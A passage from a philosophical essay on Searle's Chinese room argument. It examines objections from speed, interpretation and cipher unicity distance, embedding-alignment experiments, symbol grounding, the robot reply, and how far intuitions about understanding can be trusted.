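To support the third step, the critic describes a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, he is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

The man moves the magnet too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about $10^{15}$. If he pumps it once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, which is most of the way to the Moon. The critic might answer impatiently that speed is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything that light requires on Maxwell's theory. Maxwell could then insist that the room does contain light, though too feeble to see. The Churchlands think he would be right but that everyone would laugh at him. Only further research into light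 and electromagnetism could settle the matter.

Searle's operator is also far too slow, though by a smaller factor. To talk at about three tokens per second, he would have to perform some 190 billion operations per second instead of one.

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that he isn't entitled to his third axiom just because the room looks "semantically dark". Their own doubts about traditional AI come from its poor performance at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects.

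Steven Pinker used the example in 1997 to make a point about speed in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that slowing the waves takes them out of the range we see as light, and that we then wrongly conclude that fast waves can't be light either. Pinker thought Searle had similarly slowed the computations of a mind until we no longer think of them as understanding.

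"Light" is ambiguous here. If it means electromagnetic radiation of any kind, the dark room is full of light that we can't see. If it means only what people can see, the room is as dark as it looks, but higher-frequency waves would still be light. Similarly, the slowness of the Chinese room may distort our judgement, so that the room might understand Chinese although it seems not to. Or the slowness may prevent understanding, in which case we judge the room correctly but can't extend that judgement to a fast computer running the same program.

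Either conclusion is a problem for Searle, though they can't both be true of the same room. If the room's slowness only distorts our judgement, he can't infer from our intuition about the room that nothing in it understands. If slowness removes the understanding, he may be right about the room, but he is wrong that a computer has nothing the operator lacks, because the computer has speed.

### Searle's answer

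Searle replied in the same issue that the cases aren't alike. The explanation of light is causal "right down to the ground", since electromagnetic radiation has physical effects for scientists to discover. He argued that symbols as such have no physical powers except to bring about the next step of the program when the machine is running. Their only relevant properties are abstract and already known, so further research has nothing to find.

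He then offered the Churchlands a dilemma. If they mean the program as a purely formal object, it has no causal powers and the comparison with electromagnetism fails. If they mean the physics of the machine running it, the comparison may hold, but it doesn't help strong AI, the view that the physical medium is irrelevant.

This dilemma is a strong reply to anyone who thinks ones and zeros have a physical power to produce meaning, but it overlooks a third possibility. A running program is a physical process organised in a certain way, and many materials could have that organisation. A brass thermostat and a silicon one can both keep a house warm through physical causes, but what matters is how their parts affect one another, not what they are made of. A defender of strong AI can say that understanding depends on this sort of organisation. Searle would answer that anyone can observe from outside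 that a house is being kept warm, whereas understanding can't be observed that way. That may be true, but it is a separate argument from the dilemma.

Speed is a bigger problem for strong AI than Searle's reply suggests. A program specifies the order of its steps but usually not how long each should take. Searle makes a related point about the Chinese gym, a hall full of people imitating a neural network. The Churchlands calculate that a fair imitation of a brain, with a person for each neuron and a child for each connection, would need at least $10^{14}$ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They think we should expect such a system to think, however slow and odd it was. Searle accepts that mental features might emerge from its size and complexity, but says this would have nothing to do with computation, because one man working step by step can compute whatever the crowd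 can. He is right about what they can compute, but the crowd would finish far sooner. Anyone who thinks speed matters to minds therefore has to require something beyond the program.

### Fast thinking

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) begins with the inhabitants of *Flatland*, an 1884 fantasy about a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that they couldn't be intelligent, because the wires in a flat brain can't pass over one another. Dennett replies that signals could take turns where the wires meet, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as richly connected as anyone likes, but it would be slow. He holds that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to protect itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

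Dennett then imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans tied together with string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He thinks we can therefore call the fast machine literally a mind and deny that the slow one is. He draws a comparison with someone who defends a missile shield by saying that the right software certainly exists, although it runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile.

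Dennett thinks a mind's speed matters relative to its surroundings, and he doesn't claim that a mind appears at some fixed speed. If everything important in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

Suppose we apply Dennett's condition to understanding, and let $F(x)$ mean that $x$ runs the program fast enough for its surroundings. In the notation used earlier, with $R$ for running a program and $U$ for thereby understanding Chinese, strong AI becomes

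$$\exists C\; \Box\, \forall x\, \big((R(x,C) \wedge F(x)) \rightarrow U(x)\big).$$

The operator isn't a counterexample to this claim, because he isn't fast enough. But Dennett concedes something to Searle when he says that the right program isn't enough unless we count only programs that can run at the right speed. Searle had defined strong AI as the view that the right program is sufficient in any medium.

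Searle wouldn't accept the amended claim either. Dennett quotes a letter in which Searle wrote that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and elsewhere quotes him as saying that a robot which coped perfectly well with the world might still be a "total zombie", with no mental life. Dennett concludes that their real disagreement is about consciousness. Both think the brain's causal powers matter, but Dennett means the power to control intelligent behaviour in time for it to be useful, and Searle means the power to produce conscious states.

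### Slow minds

Speed seems much more important to intelligence than to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of aliens who process information a thousand times faster than we do. Meeting them wouldn't show that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett could answer that we are fast enough for our own surroundings, which is all he requires. But his answer has an odd result if we apply it to understanding. Suppose the people who write to the Chinese room live so slowly that 30,000 years seem like a few seconds to them. The room would then be fast enough for them and might understand their questions, but it wouldn't understand the same questions from us, even though it would do exactly the same work.

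Chess shows the difference between speed and understanding. A player who needs three days for each move will lose every timed tournament game but may do very well by post. It would be natural to say that he isn't quick-witted, but strange to say that he understands chess only when he plays by post.

Slowness can stop a person from understanding. In *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), the philosopher Peter Suber points out that if we read one word of a book a year, we would miss what it was about. But he adds that this seems to be because our brains are used to a faster supply of words. It doesn't show that a brain slowed to the same rate would also miss the point. In the Chinese room, everything slows down together. The operator's notes from the first century of work are still there in the twentieth, so the system doesn't lose track of what came before.

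Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) describes the most extreme case, a machine that performs one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, with its parts scattered far apart. At that rate, the 64 billion operations for one token would take 64 trillion years. The delays and disassembly don't change which computation the machine performs. So if running the right program is enough for a conscious experience, the machine will have one, spread over the whole period. Maudlin finds this "exceedingly odd" but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

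The Stanford Encyclopedia takes him to hold that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. He makes the narrower claim that slowness gives us no good reason to deny that computation is *sufficient* for consciousness. He eventually rejects the computational theory because of how little physical activity a program might require, not because of how long it might take. He was looking for a way to refute the theory, so his view that slowness wouldn't refute it carries some weight.

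Maudlin also gives no weight to the feeling that water pipes or beer cans can't be conscious. He has the feeling himself, but discounts it because he finds it just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons should produce a toothache. He quotes Marvin Minsky's suggestion that the operator and the Chinese-speaking mind might have separate experiences, "perhaps along different time scales". If so, a sentence that took the operator 30,000 years might seem to the Chinese-speaking mind to take a few seconds.

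The evidence so far supports Dennett's view more for practical intelligence than for understanding. The room's slowness is more likely to distort our judgement than to remove any understanding that would otherwise be there.

### Harmless and harmful idealisation

Searle can object that thought experiments always ignore practical limits, and that nobody rejects a physics problem for assuming a frictionless surface. Strong AI is a claim about anything that could run the program, so a merely possible operator is enough to test it. This is a good answer to critics whose only complaint is that nobody could live long enough to carry out the program by hand.

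The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a broader complaint that Robert Damper made in 2001. He said that a program able to pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far beyond the technology of the day that it was science fiction, and that we could learn nothing from such a case except what common sense suggests. He added that quantum mechanics shows how fallible common sense is. Programs that converse fluently now exist, so the science fiction objection has lost its force, but his warning about common sense still applies.

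An idealisation is harmless if we would reach the same verdict after putting back what it leaves out. We can ignore friction when we ask how long a puck takes to cross the ice, but not when we ask why a knot holds. Suber notes that a slow processor can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work, but that cooling the air in a balloon slows its molecules and makes the balloon shrink. We can't tell just by thinking about the Chinese room whether slowness would leave understanding intact, as with the software, or change it, as with the balloon, and Searle can't call the room's slowness harmless merely because it is a practical matter.

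The operator's speed, lifespan, boredom and arithmetical slips make no difference to the judgement about him. Even if he worked a thousand times faster, he would still be multiplying numbers that meant nothing to him.

As for the rest of the room, Suber thinks its slowness is enough by itself to give Searle's conclusion great intuitive appeal, since it is hard to see how anything that works like a post office could be intelligent. He says that if speed is irrelevant to minds, Searle has changed an irrelevant feature in a way that misleads us, and if speed is relevant, the room lacks something that a computer has. Suber doesn't show that people would judge differently if they imagined the room at full speed, and some surely wouldn't. But a reader who has pictured only one man with a few slips of paper hasn't considered the system that Searle's argument is about.

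The usual description also leaves out a difference in speed between the two languages. Searle says that his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but this is true only if we ignore response time. He can reply in English within seconds, while a reply in Chinese would take thousands of years, so the room would fail any Turing test with a time limit.

Searle could remove the difference by imagining an operator fast enough to hold a normal conversation. He would perform 190 billion operations a second and, in the memorised version, would also have a trillion numbers in his memory. Searle's method was to ask what it would be like if his own mind worked as strong AI says all minds do. Readers can imagine following rules slowly without learning Chinese, but they have no experience from which to judge what this much faster operator would notice or understand. If Searle keeps the operator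 human, we can trust what the operator says about himself, but we have to judge the whole system in a form so slow that it hardly seems to be doing anything. Speeding him up lets the system converse normally, but we can no longer take the operator's point of view.

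## Whether the symbols could mean anything one likes

Searle's operator sees only squiggles, and Searle infers that any meaning they have comes from people outside the room. In his 1990 article, the bored operator decides to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while somebody looking in through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. Searle argues that because the symbols are purely formal, there is "no limit to the number of interpretations". If he is right, nothing about the symbols or the rules favours the Chinese reading, and it is hard to see how anything in the room could understand Chinese in particular.

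McCarthy (1990), who had been making this objection since at least 1986, replied that Searle had inadvertently made a testable claim, and that it is false for any text of substantial length. Suppose the person at the window decides that the character for "dog" in a sentence means IBM. She can probably find meanings for the other characters that turn the sentence into a forecast. But all these characters must keep the same meanings when they appear again, so before long she is producing nonsense. McCarthy challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a pseudo-Chinese in which it predicts share prices.

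He admitted that such a language exists. But its rules would almost certainly be as long as the text itself and would keep growing with the conversation, whereas a dictionary and grammar of real Chinese stay the same size. No two-year-old could learn a language like that. McCarthy thinks children can learn their native language partly because what they hear doesn't have many equally good interpretations.

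### Counting the solutions to a cipher

Cryptographers can calculate how much text it takes to rule out the wrong readings. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout a message, and the key is the list of replacements. There are $26!$ possible keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, so specifying one takes $\log_2 26! \approx 88.4$ bits.

A letter could carry $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits if all letters were equally likely and independent. An English letter carries only about 1.5 on the estimate used here (after a q, the u tells us almost nothing). The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of the language. So of the $2^{4.7N}$ possible strings of $N$ letters, only about $2^{1.5N}$ are sensible English, and a wrong key will turn the cipher into sensible English with a probability of about $2^{-3.2N}$. The expected number of wrong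 keys that nevertheless seem to work is

$$2^{88.4} \times 2^{-3.2N} = 2^{\,88.4 - 3.2N}.$$

This falls to one at about 28 letters. At 40 letters it is about one in 800 billion.

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published the general result in 1949. He gave the name "unicity distance" to the length at which the solution becomes unique, which is approximately

$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D},$$

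where $H(K)$ is the uncertainty about the key and $D$ is the redundancy per letter. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, gets 27.6 letters for simple substitution in English. McCarthy's own figure was about 20, which is a little low. Shannon reports that experiments put the true value between 20 and 30, and that at 20 letters it is usually easy to find several solutions. The slip doesn't hurt McCarthy's argument, since a page of English has well over a thousand letters.

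The same reasoning helps to tell a real decipherment from a fanciful one. In December 2020, three codebreakers solved a 340-symbol message from the Zodiac, a Californian serial killer, that had gone unsolved for 51 years. *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* (von zur Gathen, 2022) puts the unicity distance of that type of cipher between 80 and 152 symbols. A solution that makes sense of all 340 is therefore very unlikely to be a fluke.

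Chinese needs a longer text because it has so many characters. McCarthy guessed that the text would need a few hundred characters at most. If a conversation draws on 3,000 different characters, each carrying 5 bits of information out of a possible 11.5, a complete key takes about 30,000 bits to specify. The formula then gives a text of roughly 4,600 characters, or several pages of a novel. A shorter text might be enough to decipher the characters that occur in it.

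Shannon's result assumes that the codebreaker knows which language the message is in and how likely its sentences are. Shannon says that for an intercepted message between Martian invaders, these probabilities might be too uncertain to mean anything. He also describes an artificial language in which every letter is equally likely and independent of the others. A substitution cipher in that language never has a unique solution, however much ciphertext one collects.

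The formula also covers only readings that swap one symbol for another in a fixed way, and Searle placed no such limit on his interpreters. McCarthy has to rely on his point about the length of the rules to answer someone who will accept any scheme. That point seems good enough, because an interpreter who needs a new rule for every sentence is putting the stock-market predictions into the rules rather than finding them in the text.

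### Matching by structure alone

McCarthy also guessed that linguists with a whole Chinese novel and no other information could work out most of the words in a year or two. Machine learning has since come close to testing this. Many language programs represent a word or passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, with similar meanings close together. Researchers found that the embeddings of words in different languages form much the same shape. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts that a rotation can map one language's words onto another's, and that a computer can find the rotation without any translated word pairs.

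Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for whole passages and for different models of the same language. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million passages as embedded by one model and a million different passages as embedded by another. It never saw the passages themselves, or any passage in both forms. It had to learn a translation $F_1$ from the first space to the second and a translation $F_2$ back again, such that

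$$F_2(F_1(x)) \approx x \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_1(x_i) \cdot F_1(x_j) \approx x_i \cdot x_j.$$

An embedding translated into the other space and back should end near where it began, and passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards. A second network was trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and vec2vec learned to produce translations that this network misclassified as genuine.

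The researchers then translated 8,192 new passages at a time and checked whether each one was closest to its true counterpart. Across twenty pairings of text models, between 82 and 100 per cent were. For one typical pairing, the true counterpart's average rank was about 4,169 before translation, which is no better than chance, and 1.19 afterwards.

The method is fragile, though. In the pairing Jha and colleagues used to test this, success fell to zero when they removed any one of the main constraints, and to 1 per cent when they cut one of the two sets of passages to 10,000. Training was so unstable that they kept the best of several runs. On hospital records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the models, and never exceeded 72 per cent with CLIP, which was trained partly on images.

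All these models learned from human writing, so they might agree because people write alike rather than because the text reflects the world. Matching text to pictures is a harder test. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) used vision models that had learned without captions and text models that had learned without pictures. They divided a collection of captioned photographs so that no photograph they used had its caption among the texts. Aligning one vision model with one text model failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but all 105 succeeded when they first pooled seven vision configurations and three text models. With pooling, on average only about 1 per cent of captions ranked above a photograph's true caption.

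That is impressive, since the program was never told which words went with which pictures. But the resulting maps classified only 19.6 per cent of images correctly, on average, across ten standard tests. Yin and colleagues also warn that a map can score highly on the measure the program maximises even when its matches are wrong. So a pair of models, like a short cryptogram, can allow a convincing but false solution that more evidence rules out.

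Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that vision and language models are still much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind are. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a structure, but rejects as unmotivated the popular "Platonic" view that they are converging on a deeper reality behind the data. McCarthy doesn't need that view, because his argument only requires the structure of a large body of text to rule out chess and the stock market as interpretations of the symbols. These experiments make it very hard to deny that structure can rule out interpretations in this way.

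### A clay tablet has a meaning too

None of this shows that anything in the room understands Chinese. A long inscription on a Babylonian clay tablet may have only one sensible reading, even though the tablet doesn't understand it. When scholars decipher the inscription, they are the ones who understand it. Searle could therefore give up his remark about chess and still keep his third axiom, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

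McCarthy also considers systems that act, such as a program that converses in Chinese. Suppose a scientist inspects the program's memory and proposes that some of its structures stand for facts about the world and others for its goals for the conversation. She can then explain most of its behaviour by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve those goals. McCarthy thinks the chance of a substantially different account working equally well is about the chance of all the air in a room collecting at one end. He says we can choose whether to add that the system "really has" these beliefs, but that we have no better basis for attributing mental states to one another.

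This is a real difference from the tablet, which has no goals and answers no questions. But Searle will say he has a better basis in at least one case, his own. The argument also assumes that a successful explanation in terms of beliefs is evidence of actual beliefs, which is close to what Searle and his critics disagree about. McCarthy shows that the Chinese reading of the room isn't an arbitrary choice by the people outside, but this leaves open whether the room itself grasps that reading.

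A unique structure can also leave open what words refer to. From a long record of chess moves, one could work out the rules of the game, but not whether the pieces were ivory or plastic, or whether there were any pieces at all. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a computer feeds a simulated world to a brain in a vat. The brain produces sentences that sound exactly like English, and a codebreaker would easily decode them as English. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam held that the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to vats, because the brain has never had any contact with them. If he is right, two speakers can have the same structure of words and mean different things by them.

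### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

The underlying difficulty is explaining how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to us. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper of that name. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from one string of meaningless marks to another and never arrive at a meaning. People can decipher ancient languages, he said, because they already have a first language and experience of the world to connect the new symbols with.

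This is a good reply to McCarthy's linguists, who know about dogs and dinner before they open the novel. It applies less clearly to vec2vec, which had no first language and still found the right correspondence. But vec2vec only matched one set of numbers to another, much as a Chinese–Korean dictionary matches words to words, and such a dictionary wouldn't help Harnad's learner. The experiment with photographs comes closer to answering the objection because its program had something besides language to work with, which is roughly what Harnad says a system needs.

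Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known modern form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone.

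The bear example now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour, since language models give sensible advice about bears, even when trained only on text. One explanation is that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas the models were trained on what millions of people wrote about animals, weapons and running away. But Bender and Koller could accept this and still say that the advice means something only to the islander, because their claim about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus being found out.

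Critics have attacked that claim in two ways. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that reference is only part of meaning, and that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for "nevertheless" or "thirteen", and for much of what people who have never seen a kiwi know about kiwis. It is less convincing for "red". Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), start from the view that a word's reference depends on its history. People today can refer to Aristotle because the name has come down to them through a chain of speakers, and perhaps a model that gets its words from human text joins the chain. But parrots and tape recorders also get their words from people, so something must distinguish the model from them. If the difference is that the model uses the words in the right way, we still have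 to explain which uses amount to understanding.

### Giving the room a camera

Many of Searle's critics accept that a computer confined to text wouldn't know what "hamburger" means. In the robot reply, they propose giving it a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it can learn about hamburgers by seeing and handling them. Searle responds by imagining that the camera's output enters the room as binary digits on a ticker tape. The rule book now tells the operator how to use the digits along with the Chinese characters, but he doesn't know that they come from a camera. Searle concludes that sensors only give the operator more symbols and more work.

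Searle is right that the operator wouldn't learn Chinese this way. But the digits from the camera differ from the other symbols because they change when someone puts a hamburger in front of it. That narrows the possible interpretations, since anyone who reads the characters as share prices now has to make sense of the digits as well. More importantly, it creates a causal connection between hamburgers and the symbols for them. On the externalist theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a state represents kiwis if it has the right sort of causal connection with kiwis, even if nothing inside the system knows about that connection, just as cells in the optic nerve carry visual information without understanding it.

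Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, made a similar complaint in 1980. He thought Searle had shown only that a little man passing signals along is the wrong kind of connection, and had wrongly concluded that no connection would do. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Tim Crane argued in a 1991 book that if the operator memorised the rules and then started acting among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. That seems likely, but he would be learning as any immigrant does, by noticing what people do when they speak, and not by following the rules.

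The robot reply concedes Searle's point against strong AI. Crane concluded that thinking can't be simply symbol manipulation, and Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But both reject Searle's further suggestion that a program with the right connections to the world would still lack meaning. Harnad ended up between their position and Searle's. He thinks grounding is necessary, but that even a grounded robot might lack the feeling of understanding.

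### Whether a wall runs a program

In the 1990s Searle applied his point about interpretation to computation. If symbols mean only what an observer takes them to mean, perhaps a physical process is a computation only because an observer treats it as one. He claimed that some pattern of molecule movements in a wall has the same formal structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so one could say the wall is running WordStar. He now thought computational theories of the mind were worse than false, because "this brain runs that program" didn't state a fact about the brain.

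The construction is easy to set out. Let $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n$ be the successive states of the wall during one minute, and let $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$ be the states that WordStar passes through while somebody types a letter. If the wall never repeats a state, one can define an interpretation $f$ by the list

$$f(w_1) = s_1, \quad f(w_2) = s_2, \quad \ldots, \quad f(w_n) = s_n.$$

Under this interpretation, the wall has just run WordStar.

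According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland all answer that this isn't what running a program means. WordStar also determines what would have happened if the typist had pressed a different key. Let $\delta(s, x)$ be the state that the program specifies after state $s$ and input $x$. A system that really runs it must be such that, for every $s$ and every $x$,

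$$\text{if it were in a state } w \text{ with } f(w) = s \text{ and received } x, \text{ it would go into a state } w' \text{ with } f(w') = \delta(s, x).$$

The list doesn't cover keys that nobody pressed, and there is no reason to expect the wall's molecules to respond to them correctly. Haugeland adds that the process must carry out the operations reliably, and that there must be definite ways to write symbols into the system and read them out. The wall has no such means of input and output, so it can't be used to save a file.

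The list has the same defect as the reading of Chinese as stock-market predictions. It needs a new entry for every moment, and whoever writes it has to know in advance what WordStar would do, so the list contains all the word processing. An interpretation of a real computer is much shorter and still works for inputs its author never thought of.

Searle can fairly say that some freedom remains. A circuit that computes "and" when high voltage stands for 1 computes "or" when low voltage does, and both readings are simple and support the right counterfactuals. But being able to choose between two readings is far from being able to choose any reading. The same conditions rule out reading the contractions of Searle's stomach as answers in Chinese, because the stomach would have contracted in the same way if the questions had been different. Searle also argues that physics has no concept of a symbol,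 so symbols must depend on an observer. Georges Rey replies that this doesn't follow, and he seems to be right, because physics has no concept of a kidney either, and kidneys don't depend on observers.

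## How far the intuition can be trusted

Someone could accept every objection so far and still find it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese. He can picture the million volumes of numbers, and he agrees that the Chinese text has only one sensible reading and that Searle never justifies the step from the operator to the whole. But it still seems to him that a clerk who understands no Chinese and a library the clerk can't read don't add up to something that understands it. Much of Searle's case now rests on that intuition, which may be strong without being good evidence.

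### When a judgement counts as evidence

A debunking argument tries to show that a judgement has a cause unconnected with its truth, and so is poor evidence. Applied to the Chinese room, it goes like this:

1. A judgement is evidence for a claim only if we would be less likely to make it were the claim false.
2. We would be about as likely to judge that nothing in the room understands Chinese even if something did.
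3. Therefore our judgement is little or no evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

This doesn't show that anything in the room understands. The intuition that nothing there understands may be correct, but it isn't evidence either way.

Bayes' theorem puts a number on "little or no evidence". Let $U$ mean that something in the room understands Chinese, and $N$ that a person who hears the story judges that nothing does. Then

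$$P(\neg U \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U)}{P(N \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U) + P(N \mid U)\,P(U)}.$$

Suppose people judge that nothing understands with probability 0.9 when nothing does, and with probability 0.8 when something does. Someone who starts out undecided, at 0.5, should then move to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 0.53.$$

His confidence has hardly changed, although the people he is listening to are right nine times out of ten when nothing understands. If the probability that they would deny understanding to something that had it were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same judgement would raise his confidence that nothing understands to 0.9. So the effect of their judgement depends almost entirely on how often they would make that mistake.

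The judgement about the operator does well on this test, but the judgement about everything else in the room does not. A person who could read Chinese would nearly always notice when he looked at a page of it, so the operator's saying that he can't is good evidence that he can't.

Premise 1 raises a difficulty because Searle and his opponents both think that if a program is enough for understanding, it is necessarily enough. One of the two suppositions in the calculation is therefore impossible. We can still sensibly ask what we would have judged if it had been true, as we do in arithmetic. A pupil who calls every odd number prime will be right about 97, but his answer is worthless as evidence, because he would also call 91 (7 × 13) prime. The two probabilities are best understood in the same way, as rates of success and error over similar cases.

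### Where the error rates could come from

To estimate those rates, we need cases where we already know the answer. In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins made this point about philosophical intuitions in general, using the example of Galileo's telescope. People who doubted what it showed of the Moon could first point it at distant objects on Earth and then go and look at them. Cummins thought that philosophers seldom have such a check on their intuitions, and that when they do have another way to find the answer, they no longer need the intuition.

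That seems a little too pessimistic here, since we can check some intuitions about minds. We judge that stones and pocket calculators don't understand anything, and presumably we are right. We also rightly judge that other people do understand things. But stones don't answer questions, and we don't usually judge people from a list of their parts. The useful test would be to describe something that does understand in the way Searle describes the room, and the only uncontroversial example is a brain.

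The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Steven Pinker ends his discussion of Searle with a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think, because they have found out that our heads are full of meat. The aliens' mistake is easy to understand, because nothing in a bare description of brain tissue suggests that it can think.

Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that we can't trust our untutored intuitions about how minds depend on matter. She objected to the assumption that the proteins in neurons are more obviously suited to producing a mind than metal or silicon. She also pointed out that mechanisms that now seem obvious, such as photosynthesis, wouldn't have seemed plausible before the science was well advanced. The example is apt because Searle himself compared the biology of thought to photosynthesis.

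The brain is the one case where we know the answer, and a description of its parts leads us to expect no understanding where there is some. That suggests that $P(N \mid U)$ is high for things described part by part, though one case is a very small sample. It also discredits only the intuition "I can't see how this could understand", not "I can see that this couldn't understand". Searle would say that he has the second, because he thinks symbols plainly can't give rise to meaning. But the two are hard to tell apart by introspection, and the aliens would presumably have said that they had the second as well.

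Searle says we credit apes and dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves, with eyes, a nose and skin. The room behaves as if it understood Chinese, but it has no eyes or nose apart from the operator's, and it would lack them whether or not it understood. If we deny that the room understands because it lacks these features, our judgment is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

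Turing hid the machine from the judge so that seeing it would not influence the verdict, much as an orchestra might put a screen in front of the players at an audition. Searle shows us what is inside. Whether this introduces a bias or supplies information depends on what we find and what we know about it. If we found an answer table, that should affect our judgment, because we understand fairly well how a table produces its replies. If we found a trillion numbers and a man multiplying them, we would know how the system was made but not which of its features mattered.

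### Letting science overrule us

In a comment published alongside Searle's paper in 1980, Ned Block said that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that intuitions can sometimes be overruled, and sometimes should be. He also argued that we may need to adjust our concept of understanding to fit the facts if certain robots turn out to belong to the same natural kind as humans. A natural kind is a category, such as gold or mammals, whose members share an underlying nature.

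Whales illustrate his point. People once classed them as fish, which was reasonable because whales have fins and never leave the sea. Biologists then found that whales have more in common with cows than with fish in the respects that explain how they live and reproduce, and nobody now defends the old classification by saying that whales still seem like fish.

Block made this complaint shortly after using an intuition of his own against functionalism, in his thought experiment about a nation imitating a brain. But he was mainly interested in whether the nation would feel pain, and one can consistently trust intuitions about pain more than intuitions about thought.

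Jerome Wakefield developed the idea in 2003, drawing on Block's later work, and called it "the essentialist objection". He said that a computational theory of meaning is a scientific theory, not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "meaning". The evidence for it is how much it explains, so it may be right even if it clashes with our intuitions. Physicists who said that heat is the motion of molecules weren't describing how people used the word "heat", so it would have been no objection that a hot stove doesn't seem to be moving.

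This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an intuition can refute a theory by itself, but it works only if the theory explains a great deal. Scientists accepted the theory of molecular motion because it explained melting, pressure and the behaviour of gases. Engineers have built programs that converse, but a working program isn't yet a theory of what understanding is. Wakefield himself doesn't think computational accounts have succeeded, and he argues that they leave the meaning of a thought too indeterminate. So Block and Wakefield show that a scientific theory could justify rejecting the intuition, but not that one already does. For now, we should hold the intuition less firmly, to a degree that depends on how likely we think the computational theory is to succeed.

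### Whether the dispute is about a word

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker said that Searle was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*". In Pinker's view, we hesitate to apply the word to cases too unlike the typical ones, as the room is, but nothing of scientific interest depends on whether we apply it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said something similar in 1984, when he compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim.

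Part of the early dispute was about the word "understand". Roger Schank explained in 1978 that when he said his program SAM understood a story, he meant that it could build a linked chain of causes and events representing what had happened. SAM met that definition, but nobody would conclude that it knew what a hamburger tastes like, or even that a hamburger is food. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who sided with Searle about the room, thought Schank's camp had used the word too broadly. Schank later came to a similar view, and by 2015 he was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it.

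Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt, in a 2002 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, wanted to replace the intuition with a test. They conceded that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they defended an empirical version, which holds that it is possible to program a computer that convincingly meets our ordinary criteria for understanding. They said we need a definition of "understand" that we can check to settle whether anyone has done so. They took theirs from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for whom understanding a word means having an "intension" for it, roughly a way of determining what the word applies to. Simon and Eisenstadt examined three programs, found suitable intensions in them, and concluded that the evidence for understanding in computers was overwhelming. They even thought understanding was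 easier to establish in a machine than in a human, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

A definition like this makes the question easier to answer, but only by moving the disagreement to the definition itself. Someone who thinks the room lacks understanding will also think that having an intension in Carnap's sense isn't enough for understanding. That person has at least as much reason to reject the definition as Simon and Eisenstadt have to propose it.

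I think Pinker is only partly right that the question is verbal. Suppose everyone agrees about which questions the room can answer, what it keeps track of, where it fails and how it works. Whether that competence is the right sort to count as "understanding" may well depend on how we choose to use the word. But Searle is also asking whether anything in the room is aware of what the symbols mean. No decision about English could settle that, any more than it could settle whether a lobster feels pain. This part of his question is about consciousness, and it is also the hardest part to test.

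### The intuition pump

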